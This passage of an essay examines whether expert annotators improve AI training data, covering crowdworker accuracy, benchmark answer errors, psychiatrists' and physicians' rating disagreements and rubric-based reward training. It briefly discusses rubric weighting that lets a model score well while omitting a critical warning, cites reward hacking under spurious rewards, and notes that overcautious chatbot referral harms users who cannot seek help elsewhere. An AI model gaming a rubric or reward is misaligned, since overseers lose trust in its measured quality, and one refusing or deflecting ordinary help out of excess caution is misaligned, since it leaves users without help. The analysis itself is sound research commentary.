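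In their main experiments, Hosking and colleagues combined several workers' marks by taking the most common one. This may have made the results less accurate, because a majority vote works badly when most people miss most errors. If each of five workers has a 30% chance of noticing a particular error, a majority notices it only 16% of the time, but at least one worker notices it 83% of the time. A developer looking for errors would do better to have someone examine an answer as soon as one annotator objects, and accept some false alarms.

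People who sell expert annotation often find the study useful, but it is better evidence for careful checking than for expertise. The "experts" were the researchers themselves, who had time but no special knowledge of the products or news stories. Crowdworkers received £0.60 for checking a pair of answers and earned a median of over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took them less than three minutes. They were told to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia, but they couldn't have checked many in that time.

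The workers weren't obviously careless, either. They all had perfect approval ratings from earlier tasks. In the first part of the study, the researchers sometimes slipped in an answer to a different question, and the workers rated it below the real answer more than 97% of the time. This kind of attention check catches people who aren't reading, but it misses people who read a wrong answer and believe it.

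### Questions that a web search does not answer

On some questions, non-experts do worse than experts even when they have plenty of time. Specialists wrote the 448 multiple-choice questions in GPQA (2023), which cover biology, physics and chemistry, so that outsiders could not simply look up the answers. According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled people from outside the field got 34% right, after spending over half an hour per question on average with unrestricted web access. Guessing among the four options would have got 25%. People who had or were working towards a doctorate in the field got 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes that they recognised in retrospect.

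More outsiders would have helped only if their wrong answers were spread across the options. If 34 in 100 choose the right option and 22 choose each of the other three, the right option wins if enough people vote. But if 45 choose the same wrong option, the right one loses, and adding voters makes that more certain. Specialists who write questions to defeat outsiders probably include many tempting wrong options.

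GPQA therefore shows how large the gap between specialists and outsiders can be, rather than how large it usually is. This is even more true of GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that developers have often used to test models. It includes only questions that both specialist checkers answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong.

GPQA's original comparison between people and AI is out of date. GPT-4 scored 39% on the Diamond questions when the benchmark came out. By September 2026, the top score on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page was 95.45%, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and Vals AI had stopped testing new models because there was so little room left for improvement. The Diamond set can't provide a fair human score for comparison, because it includes only questions that the specialists who checked them got right. On the full set, however, specialists scored only 65% to 74%. A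 developer that wants one opinion on a closed question of this kind would now probably do better to ask a leading model than a specialist.

### Models as annotators

A model that does well in exams may still be a poor annotator, because annotation also requires applying someone else's categories to messy material. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 1,000 items from finance, law and biomedicine that experts had labelled by consensus. Among the four models without extended reasoning, the best average was about 69%. The best result was 86.5% on one legal dataset but below 50% on another. Telling these four models to think step by step lowered each model's average, and the two reasoning models rarely did significantly better.

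Models have improved greatly since then, so these scores are weak evidence of how well a leading model would do now. Tseng and colleagues also counted the experts' labels as correct by definition, so a model that gave the right label where an expert was wrong would have lost a mark. Testing newer models the same way would not fix this.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, avoided this problem by measuring agreement without assuming that anyone was right. They took 14 published political science studies that had sorted texts into categories, such as whether a passage was about fiscal policy. The three researchers, all doctoral students in the field, labelled a sample of the texts, as did 13 models and 165 American crowdworkers, all with the same instructions. For the comparison with the crowd, the researchers used 20 texts from each study,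 half chosen because the models disagreed about them.

The models agreed with the doctoral students more than the crowdworkers did. Average agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.33 for the models and 0.20 for the crowdworkers, and the models had higher agreement in 11 of the 14 studies. Both averages are low partly because half the texts were hard. Several of the 13 models were small ones from 2024, so a current selection might have a larger lead.

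Doctoral students are not specialists in all 14 subjects, so Nakamura and colleagues also recruited five political scientists with doctorates to label 20 texts each in their own areas. On the texts where the models had largely agreed, two specialists gave the same label 93% of the time. The specialists agreed with the doctoral students 90% of the time, with the models 89.5% of the time, and with individual crowdworkers 68% of the time. On the texts where the models disagreed, the specialists agreed with each other 60% of the time, so their labels do not set a clear standard for judging other annotators.

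On the clear texts, a model or a trained non-specialist, but not a single crowdworker, could largely replace a specialist. If the crowdworkers' mistakes were independent, a majority of five would agree with the specialists about 81% of the time, which is still less often than the models did. The sample of specialists and texts was small, and the results may overstate the models' performance because the researchers picked the clear texts by looking for ones on which the models agreed.

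The crowdworkers who annotated TikTok comments for Hakimi and colleagues did much better than those in Nakamura and colleagues' study, probably partly because the methods differed. Hakimi and colleagues tested their workers beforehand and compared the expert with the majority answer, whereas Nakamura and colleagues screened workers mainly for attention and compared them individually.

Crowdworkers have trouble competing with models on price, even when they are equally accurate. Hakimi and colleagues paid about 8.3 cents for each human label and about a tenth of a cent for each label from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. For quick judgements about short texts, generalists therefore face more competition from models than from experts.

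### Credentials and tested skill

Duhaime's argument for choosing annotators by their results depends on credentials being a poor guide to who labels well and tests being a good one. The evidence is better for the claim about tests than for the claim about credentials.

Crowdwork platforms award the weakest credentials. According to *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022), about 17% of the annotations in one task were blank when the researchers admitted Mechanical Turk workers with approval rates above 80%. With a minimum of 95%, blanks fell to about 1.7%, so the rating did help screen out people who made no effort. But obviously bad annotations turned up at every approval level, and some workers with the platform's "master" qualification consistently did poor work.

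In *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans* (2024), researchers required the crowdworkers who judged explanations to have an approval rate of at least 98% over at least 5,000 tasks. The workers' chance-corrected agreement was only 0.139. The researchers then replaced them with graduate students, trained the students with examples of good and bad explanations, and kept those who answered at least nine of ten test questions correctly. This was probably sensible, but it cannot show whether degrees matter, because the students differed from the crowdworkers in training and testing as well as education.

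Screening tests work best when they resemble the job. *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (2020) describes a project that hired annotators to find factual mistakes in computer-written stories. The researchers had candidates from Mechanical Turk check a story whose mistakes were already known, then hired those who found at least 70% of them and paid about $20 an hour. This worked better than the other ways of recruiting on the platform that they tried. They also tried using five annotators per story, which raised costs considerably without changing the results much.

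A qualification test can also select for consistency rather than correctness. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) put Mechanical Turk workers through two rounds of qualification before asking them to evaluate summaries. Workers who passed agreed strongly with each other but agreed with experts less than the researchers had expected. The researchers concluded that these workers needed more training in correctness.

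Nakamura and colleagues tested whether education predicted the quality of crowdworkers' labels. Workers with at least a bachelor's degree agreed with the doctoral students about 5 percentage points more often than other workers did. When the researchers adjusted for differences in the tasks people had worked on, the gap shrank to about 3 points, which could easily be chance. The pattern was the same for political knowledge and following the news. However, the margin of error was wide enough to include a benefit of 10 points, and a bachelor's degree in any subject indicates much less specialised expertise than a medical licence.

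A better experiment would give the same difficult test to physicians and to people without medical training, match people from the two groups who got the same score, and compare their labels on new questions. None of these studies did that, so they don't show whether a degree adds anything once a developer knows someone's test score. It plausibly does, because a test covers only the mistakes its writers thought of. A pharmacist's training includes many drug interactions that aren't on the test, and an annotator will sooner or later meet one of them.

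### Wrong answers in tests that experts wrote

Experts also make mistakes, which do the most damage when everyone treats their answers as the truth. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 academic questions, to test leading models. Almost 1,000 people contributed, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), published in *Nature*. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, including $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions. A question advanced only if leading models failed to answer it. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant field then gave feedback, and organisers and expert reviewers approved the final selection.

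In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientific research, audited the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It judged about 29% of the answers wrong or misleading in light of published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully verify the answer. FutureHouse used AI to help reach its judgements, and some of those could also be wrong. Scale AI later did its own check and estimated an error rate of 18%, though either figure is high for a test that specialists wrote and other specialists reviewed.

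Part of the explanation may be that questions were accepted only if models failed them. A model usually "fails" a question whose official answer is wrong, so the rule removes mostly good questions and raises the share of bad ones. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 got past the models. Suppose that 5% of the attempts, or 3,500, had wrong official answers and that no model happened to give the same wrong answer. All 3,500 would have got through and made up 27% of the questions that reached the reviewers. A developer that orders 2,000 medical questions on condition that its current model gets them wrong can have the same problem.

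Repairing such a test takes far more work than the first review did. *HLE-Verified* (2026) confirmed 668 of the exam's 2,500 questions as correct and revised another 1,143 that were flawed but fixable, leaving 689 in neither group. Not all of the 1,143 had wrong answers, because the review also counted ambiguous wording and explanations that did not match the answer as flaws. Two experts worked independently on each repair, models checked the result for consistency, and another round of expert review settled what remained. The paper also reports a strong link between models' confidence and errors in the question or its official answer. Models can therefore help to find experts' mistakes, though experts still have to confirm them.

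*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that mistakes from older datasets reappear in newer benchmarks, sometimes in many variants of the same item, because developers treat the original label as settled. The most common fault the audit found was labels that favored an answer for satisfying the rule used to generate the test item, such as a length limit, when the other answer served the user better. Hiring people with better degrees would not fix this, because the fault lies in the design of the test.

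### Which judgements need an expert

The case for paying experts is weakest for short texts that any careful reader can understand, such as headlines or hostile comments. On these texts, a few tested generalists with clear instructions come close to an expert, and a model may come just as close for much less money. For long answers full of checkable facts, developers should first try paying generalists for more time, since the crowdworkers who trusted confident answers had less than three minutes to check two answers.

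The case for experts is stronger when the work being judged is fluent and its faults are subtle, as with good machine translations, or when finding a fault takes knowledge that an outsider would not think to look up. It was also once stronger for closed questions with short answers, but models now answer many of these better than a typical specialist does. The specialist's job is increasingly to write sound questions and to check the official answer when a model gives a different one with high confidence.

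Many developers will want generalists to label everything and an expert to review only the disputed items. This would have worked well for the TikTok comments, because the expert nearly always agreed with the crowd when it was unanimous. It would work badly for the ibuprofen question, because generalists may all prefer the answer without the kidney warning, and the pharmacist would then never review the question. In fields where generalists lack the relevant knowledge, an expert therefore also has to check a random sample of the items on which they all agreed.

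## What follows when qualified experts disagree

Having an expert check a sample of generalists' labels works if another expert would give much the same labels. Two pharmacists would probably agree that an answer about ibuprofen should mention the kidneys. On other questions, equally qualified people disagree for reasons they can explain, so it is unclear what a developer gets when it pays for an expert's judgement.

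### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions, addiction and ADHD. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, each answered 90 messages, and the psychiatrists did not know which model had written which answer. They scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy, correctness and "boundaries", meaning how clearly the answer explained the limits of a chatbot's role. They used a shared rubric that described each score, and had first spent 90 minutes together practising and discussing their differences.

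The psychiatrists still agreed poorly. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers. Researchers conventionally call anything below 0.40 poor, and here the figures ranged from 0.09 for boundaries to 0.30 for active listening. Even for active listening, about 70% of the variation came from differences between the psychiatrists and from chance.

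Jafari and colleagues report the most disagreement on suicide and self-harm, though answers about hallucinations were just as disputed as those about suicide. On a five-point scale, ratings differed from the three raters' mean by an average of 0.60 points for answers about suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. The 0.14-point gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is small, but the six most disputed answers all concerned suicide or self-harm, where bad advice can do the most damage.

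In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different approaches to rating. Rater A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and was fairly generous if it could not. Rater B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold reply might make them close the chat. Rater C stressed how much users differ in culture and circumstances, which a chatbot cannot see.

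These approaches led to very different scores for boundaries. C gave high marks only if the answer reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional, and so gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that A gave a 4.

In the published rubric, a 5 on the two harm scales means no foreseeable harm, so C's high scores would mean that C found the answers safer than the other raters did. Jafari and colleagues interpret the scores the opposite way, as showing that C thought the answers more dangerous. Their broader description of C as the strictest rater depends on that interpretation, though C's explanation of the boundaries scores does not.

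The ratings show that trained psychiatrists can disagree even with a shared rubric, but three raters are far too few to show how common each approach is. If the researchers had recruited someone other than C, the result for boundaries might have been quite different. The 360 answers give precise estimates for these three people, all of whom trained in the United States, but no information about other psychiatrists. None of them rated the same answer twice, so some of the disagreement may be ordinary inconsistency.

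### Better agreement among physicians and lawyers

Physicians grading answers for HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, agreed more often than the psychiatrists did. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, who decided whether an answer met one of 34 "consensus criteria". The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, nearly all of which had exactly two graders. Much of their agreement could be due to chance, because 77% of the judgements were "met", and two physicians choosing at random in those proportions would have disagreed only about 35% of the time. Corrected for chance, agreement was about 0.36.

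The disagreement in HealthBench also had a different source from that in the psychiatrists' study, where psychiatrist A gave a higher score than psychiatrist C in 52% of comparisons and a lower one in only 15%. Consistent differences in leniency between HealthBench's physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in judgements. Most of the variation (82%) depended on the particular case, and neither medical specialty nor the wording of the criterion explained much of it.

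Missing information was one cause of disagreement that a developer could address. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the user's message was ambiguous or left out context, compared with 13.2% of cases with no such uncertainty. Where the medical evidence was uncertain, they disagreed on only 13.4%, perhaps because they could agree that a good answer would admit the uncertainty. A developer could reduce some disagreement by telling graders, for example, whether a person asking about ibuprofen has kidney disease. But ambiguous or incomplete messages explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most disagreement would probably remain.

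Lawyers agreed slightly more, at least when they used rubrics. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 practising lawyers to judge AI-written answers to 30 legal tasks, such as revising an indemnity clause. Forty of them came through Snorkel AI, a supplier that also supported the study. In the 206 cases where more than one lawyer scored the same answer, agreement was 0.44, which Yang and colleagues call moderate.

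The same lawyers also made preference comparisons. The researchers had used different instructions to produce excellent, good and intermediate versions of each answer. A lawyer's choice matched the majority choice of the other lawyers 66.2% of the time. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another somewhat more often, though the lawyers worked with harder material and usually saw different versions of the answers.

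Neither figure shows that the lawyers were recognising good legal work. When they scored with a rubric, they agreed moderately with one another but rated the better version higher only 54.2% of the time, where chance is 50%. Lawyers using a rubric can all agree that a memo mentions a deadline, whether or not that makes it a better memo. When they compared versions instead, they picked the better one 66.9% of the time and took less than half as long, but the better version was nearly always longer. When 12 of the lawyers returned to judge 300 pairs in which the researchers had made the weaker version longer, the share choosing the excellent version fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. This is not necessarily bias, because longer answers may contain more useful analysis, but some of the lawyers' agreement may have been about length.

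The three studies used different statistics, so their figures give only a rough ranking, but the order makes sense given what the experts had to decide. The psychiatrists scored broad qualities on a five-point scale and had to decide for themselves what a chatbot's proper role was. The physicians gave a yes or no on one criterion at a time, and the lawyers awarded points for specific elements of a document. In both cases, whoever wrote the criteria had already decided much of what a good answer should contain, so the experts may have agreed more partly because they had fewer contentious choices left to make.

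### When averages misrepresent the experts

Developers usually deal with disagreement by averaging. If one rater's reliability is r, the reliability of the average of k raters is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Across all the psychiatrists' ratings, the reliability of a single rating (r) is 0.27, so the average of three has a reliability of 0.53. Reaching 0.75, which researchers conventionally call excellent, would take nine psychiatrists, or 32 for boundaries alone. Adding psychiatrists would make the average more stable, but it wouldn't make the average a good guide to how a chatbot should behave.

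Suppose an answer recommends seeing a therapist and makes no diagnosis, but never mentions that the user is talking to an AI. In the psychiatrists' rubric, a 4 for boundaries requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a recommendation of professional care where needed. A 2 means the answer has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. This answer fits half of each description. Psychiatrist A would probably give it a 4 and Psychiatrist C a 2, for an average of 3. But a 3 means the answer has a partial disclaimer and is slightly too directive. This answer has no disclaimer and isn't directive, so neither psychiatrist would defend a 3.

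Averaging can also hide what the experts want. If someone tells a chatbot they sometimes wish they wouldn't wake up, one psychiatrist might want it to give a crisis line at once and say little else. Another might want it to keep the person talking, believing the first response would drive them away.

| Answer | Expert who favours referral | Expert who favours talking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
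| Gives a crisis line at once | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Asks questions and keeps talking | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Offers vague sympathy and mentions "support" | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A reward model trained on the averages would learn that all three answers are equally good, which neither expert believes. Hiring more experts would not help if they were evenly split. If 60% favoured referral, the averages would be 3.4, 2.6 and 3, and the model would learn to refer people at once. The developer would then have chosen its policy on suicidal users through its recruiting, possibly without noticing.

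### Discussion, narrower criteria or separate labels

An alternative is adjudication, in which the experts discuss a disputed item or a senior colleague settles it. This works well for oversights, because a physician who missed the kidney warning will usually change the rating once a colleague points it out. Jafari and colleagues doubt it would have helped their psychiatrists, who had already discussed the rubric and would have had to give up a defensible approach to reach agreement. The researchers also worry that long discussion produces conformity rather than better judgement.

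They are probably right about some of the disagreement, but they may be giving up too early on the boundaries scores. The rubric had no score for an answer that recommends professional help without mentioning that it comes from an AI. The psychiatrists might have spotted this gap by discussing a few disputed answers. They could then have agreed on what the scores meant, even if they still disagreed about what a chatbot should do.

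Adjudication by a third vote adds little work. In HealthBench, having a third physician judge only the disputed cases would raise the number of judgements per case from about two to about 2.2. But if the first two physicians disagree about how cautious to be, the third vote mostly reflects how cautious the third physician prefers to be.

Narrower criteria can separate the facts about an answer from the choice of how to score it. The developer could replace the boundaries score with three questions: whether the answer says it comes from an AI, whether it recommends professional help when needed, and whether it avoids making a diagnosis. A and C would probably agree on these questions in nearly every case. They would still disagree about how many points the reminder about AI was worth, but the developer could decide that once and openly instead of averaging their scores 360 times.

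Better criteria can remove only some of the disagreement. Differences between HealthBench's criteria explained less than 7% of the variation in disagreement, so rewording the criteria would probably leave most of the disagreement in place. The legal rubrics had many specific criteria, but about three-quarters of comparisons on individual criteria were ties. Yang and colleagues suggest that lawyers may recognise qualities, such as persuasive force, that are hard to list in advance.

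A developer can also keep each expert's ratings separate. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to describe their clinical approach before they start, and recording it with their ratings. A crisis hotline could then give more weight to clinicians whose approach suits its callers. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot can't do this so easily, because it doesn't know whether the next user is curious or in danger. It could still treat strong disagreement among the experts as a reason to be careful or to involve a person.

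Keeping labels separate requires more raters per item, because a split between two physicians shows only that they disagree. The chatbot must still give some answer, but separate labels at least force the developer to decide which approach to follow and let others see that decision.

### Annotators as assistants, witnesses or representatives

Who should make that decision depends on the annotators' role. Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. Under the extension model, annotators apply the developer's own judgement to more cases than its staff have time for. Under the evidence model, they help the developer learn things it doesn't know, such as facts or a community's attitudes. Under the authority model, they have standing to decide how the system should behave because they represent the people it affects.

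InstructGPT mostly fits the extension model, since OpenAI chose annotators who agreed with its researchers. Under this model, the developer can overrule any annotator who departs from its wishes, and it would need experts only if it wanted to follow expert standards. For example, a company would need a psychiatrist if it wanted its chatbot to say what a competent psychiatrist would say, but not if it just wanted the chatbot to sound cheerful.

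The case for hiring experts is strongest under the evidence model, as long as the question is factual. A pharmacist is a better source than a random member of the public on whether two drugs interact. If pharmacists disagree, at least one of them is probably wrong, and the developer has reason to discuss the item or collect more opinions. When the question is whether people would find an answer offensive, a representative sample is usually better evidence than a panel of professors. Disagreement is then part of what the developer wants to measure, and removing annotators who differ from the majority would distort the measurement.

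Under the authority model, the case for experts is weak. Coyne compares the annotators to a small legislature whose authority comes from random or representative selection and from the developer's consent to be bound by the result. Expert networks choose people in almost the opposite way. A medical licence allows a physician to make serious decisions, usually with a particular patient who has consented to treatment, but it does not authorize the physician to decide how much risk millions of strangers should take.

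Experts also bring values that their patients may not share. A physician may be blamed for an injury but seldom for the pain or expense that excessive caution causes, so physicians might prefer more caution than patients would. As Jafari and colleagues point out, a chatbot that ends conversations and refers people elsewhere harms those who can't afford to go elsewhere most. Patients, carers and peer support workers might weigh the risks and benefits of caution differently. A developer would have to recruit some people with kidney disease or suicidal thoughts deliberately, because a random sample of the public would include few of them.

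### Facts and acceptable risk in the ibuprofen answer

The ibuprofen question involves all three roles. Suppose, for illustration, that three days of ibuprofen would injure the kidneys of one in 2,000 people who take the two blood-pressure drugs. Pharmacists and kidney specialists are the right people to estimate that number, but the estimate alone doesn't determine whether the chatbot should tell everyone to avoid ibuprofen until they have spoken to a doctor. That advice would prevent some injuries, but it would also leave some people in pain and send others to appointments they didn't need, and how to weigh these outcomes is not a pharmacological question.

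A developer could divide the work as follows.

| Question | Annotators' role | Whom to ask | What to do about disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is kidney injury? | Evidence about a fact | Pharmacists and kidney specialists | Discuss it and check the research |
| Do patients understand the warning? | Evidence about people | A range of patients | Report how many understood it |
| How likely must injury be before the chatbot advises against ibuprofen? | Authority | A representative group, including patients, with the experts' estimate in front of them | Vote, with protection for people at high risk |
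| Should the answer sound formal or friendly? | Extension | Annotators trained on the company's style | Clarify the instructions |

Coyne recommends this kind of division, but it is harder than it looks in the table. Coyne's example of a purely factual question is whether a model states the right dose of a medicine. But a maximum daily dose includes a decision about how large a safety margin to leave, so even a pharmacist who repeats the official limit is passing on someone's judgement about acceptable risk. Separate groups of annotators also cost more, and someone still has to decide how much each group's answers should count in training.

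Some of these choices can vary by user. The chatbot could state the risk, ask about kidney disease and let the user decide, which would leave less for a panel to settle. The developer would still have to choose how strongly to word the warning and when to insist that the user see a doctor.

Few companies are likely to accept binding decisions from a public panel, and Coyne accepts that one advantage of the extension model is that it keeps responsibility with the developer. A company that sets its own threshold for risk should then say so. If it advertises that physicians approved its chatbot's answers, users may reasonably think the threshold was based on medical knowledge when it was the company's own choice.

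### Ratings that change when the question is repeated

All these remedies depend on each annotator having a view to record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check this before combining labels. Decades of survey research show that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. Annotators may also misread the task. On this account, only some ratings express a stable preference that a model could usefully learn.

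Ghafouri and colleagues searched two public datasets for annotators who had rated the same or nearly the same material more than once. In PRISM, which contains people's ratings of chatbot replies, one annotator saw the same reply to "Hello" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is from 0 to 100, another annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, an annotator's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

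This kind of inconsistency may not average out. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated requests about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half. Part of this gap could arise because someone who scores nearly every request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts, but Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing them would produce a better model.

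The annotators in these datasets were not judging as domain experts. Expertise should help when a question has a factual answer, but it doesn't guarantee consistency. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists who reviewed the same borderline breast biopsies twice repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time. A representative public panel might do worse on an unfamiliar question about drug risks, unless its members had time to learn about it and discuss it before voting.

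Having experts score some answers twice would help a developer tell stable disagreement from random variation. If, a month later, C gave the same answer a 2 again and A gave it another 4, their disagreement would be stable, and the developer would have to choose between them or find someone with the authority to choose. If their scores varied at random, averaging would be the right response. Neither the psychiatrists' study nor HealthBench included such a check. Repeating 36 of the 360 answers would have added 10% to the psychiatrists' work.

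## Whether expert data makes better models

Labels from accurate, consistent experts are worth buying only if they improve the trained model enough to justify their extra cost. Accurate labels usually help, but some correct labels don't improve a model at all, and a larger set of less accurate labels can improve it more than a smaller set of accurate ones.

### Correct labels that have no effect

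Researchers who train models on rubrics often use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, perhaps 16, and a judge scores each answer. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely, so only differences within the group matter. Suppose a pharmacist's rubric for a question about ibuprofen awards 10 points for the kidney warning. If none of the 16 answers contains the warning, or all of them do, the criterion changes every score equally and has no effect. The pharmacist is right to include the criterion, but it only helps a model that gives the warning some of the time.

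Developers can also compensate for the lower accuracy of cheap labels by buying more of them. If annotators pick the better of two answers with probability p and make their mistakes at random, the number of comparisons needed to learn a preference is roughly proportional to 1/(2p − 1)². If experts are right 90% of the time and generalists 80%, a developer needs about 1.8 times as many comparisons from generalists. At the earlier prices of $11.88 for experts and $2.50 for generalists, the generalists are still cheaper. If generalists are right only 60% of the time, the developer needs 16 times as many, and experts are much cheaper. If most generalists make the same mistake, collecting more comparisons from them will not correct it.

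A more accurate reward model doesn't guarantee a better chatbot either. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, were only weakly, and in some cases inversely, related to how well the reward models worked in use. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) simulated tests of reward models with a fixed annotation budget. Including more answers per prompt made the tests better at predicting results when the reward model picked the best of several finished answers, but not significantly better when the reward model guided training. Evidence that a reward model picks the right answer more often is therefore weaker than evidence about a model trained with it.

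### What a fair test would look like

A fair test would start with one base model and one set of questions. Experts, tested generalists and a leading AI model would each supply judgements in the same form. Researchers would train a separate copy of the base model on each source's judgements, using the same recipe and amount of computing. Other experts would then compare the trained models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. The researchers would also repeat each training run, because two runs with identical data can turn out differently.

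The test would also need a control group. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models improved substantially even with spurious rewards. Some of a model's improvement after training on experts' rubrics might therefore have happened with meaningless rubrics too.

Expert and generalist data can be compared using an equal number of labels or an equal amount of money, and the two comparisons can have different results. The $1.07 million that pays for 2,000 expert rubrics would pay for about 9,500 from generalists who spent as long on each one. A test with 2,000 rubrics from each group would show whose rubrics are better, but not whether 2,000 expert rubrics are more useful than 9,500 generalist ones.

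Published controlled tests of whether expert data makes better models are hard to find, and the two closest did not train on rubrics written by experts. *Rubricon* (2026) trained the same model with the same recipe on two sets of rubrics and scored the results against physicians' criteria, but AI models wrote both sets. *Writer-R1* (2026) matched the training budgets and varied only how a model constructed its rubrics for creative and other open-ended writing. A model fine-tuned with the better rubrics outscored one fine-tuned with the other rubrics and then trained further with reinforcement learning.

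*Autorubric* (2026) used expert-curated criteria for 402 prompts. Training with them raised a small model's score from 0.756 to 0.795, but the experiment did not include rubrics from another source for comparison. The rest of the process can be cheap, as the AI judge cost about $12 in total. At the earlier price of $534 each, 402 expert rubrics would cost about $215,000, though criteria for following instructions probably take less time to write than medical ones.

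Researchers could test this for preference comparisons with an existing dataset, MultiPref. It contains 10,461 comparisons, each labeled by two crowdworkers and two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). Researchers could train one reward model on each group's labels. At the prices given earlier, the money needed for crowdworkers to label all 10,461 pairs would cover expert labels for only about 2,200. *ResponseRank* mixes the two groups by picking one of the four labels at random for each pair, so its results don't show whether expert labels make a better model.

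### Models trained on physicians' rubrics

The nearest thing to a fair test comes from Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They worked at Scale AI, which sells expert data. In their basic method, a judge model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ),

where c is 1 for a criterion the answer meets and 0 otherwise, and w is the criterion's weight. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfalls, which describe a mistake to avoid, have a weight of 0.9, and an answer earns this by avoiding the mistake.

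For the ibuprofen question, suppose the kidney warning is essential, suggesting paracetamol and asking about kidney disease are both important, and claiming that food removes the danger is a pitfall. The weights add up to 3.3. An answer that meets every criterion except the warning scores 2.3/3.3, or 0.70. An answer that gives the warning and avoids the pitfall but does nothing else scores only 0.58, so training would favour the more dangerous answer. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of weighted sums, since a model can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. It describes one alternative that gives credit for a group of criteria only if the answer meets them all.

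Gunjal and colleagues compared sources of rubrics using HealthBench, for which physicians wrote the rubrics. They set aside 1,000 conversations and trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on about 3,500 of the others. In this experiment, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one rating from 1 to 10, a method that had worked better overall than the weighted sum. The scores below are for trained models.

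| Source of the training signal | Score on held-out conversations |
|---|---|
| Experts' answers, which the model imitated | 20.4% |
| A judge's rating, with no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| A judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

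Letting the rubric-writing model see a reference answer raised the score by 3.9 points, and using physicians' own rubrics instead gave no further benefit. If a physician can write a good answer in half an hour but needs two hours for a rubric, having a model turn answers into rubrics would cut the cost of the physician's time by three-quarters. How the developer used expert answers mattered more than who wrote the rubrics, because training the model to imitate expert answers produced the worst score in the table.

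The 1.1-point lead over physicians' rubrics is probably too small to mean anything. Elsewhere in the paper, a very similar run with model-written rubrics and reference answers scored 37.2%, which differs from the score in the table by 1.3 points. The comparison also favoured the physicians' rubrics, because physicians' criteria determined the final scores and a model trained on those rubrics had therefore trained on similar criteria.

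The score for unaided model-written rubrics depends on which model wrote them. The 32.0% in the table is for rubrics written by OpenAI's o3-mini. When GPT-4o wrote them without a reference answer, the trained model scored 34.2%, close to the result for physicians. Both o3-mini and GPT-4o are now old models. Gunjal and colleagues, whose company sells expert guidance, conclude that such guidance is crucial, but their results suggest that its advantage over a good model was already small in 2025.

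Another Scale AI experiment was more favourable to human-written data. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), models trained on human-written rubrics outscored models trained on synthetic ones on seven of nine measures. This is only moderate evidence, because nine coin tosses would give seven or more heads 9% of the time, and the nine measures were not independent. Adding new criteria during training, based on comparisons of the model's own answers, improved results further. Even an expert who writes a rubric in advance can't know what mistakes the model will make later in training.

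### Judges that use human rubrics

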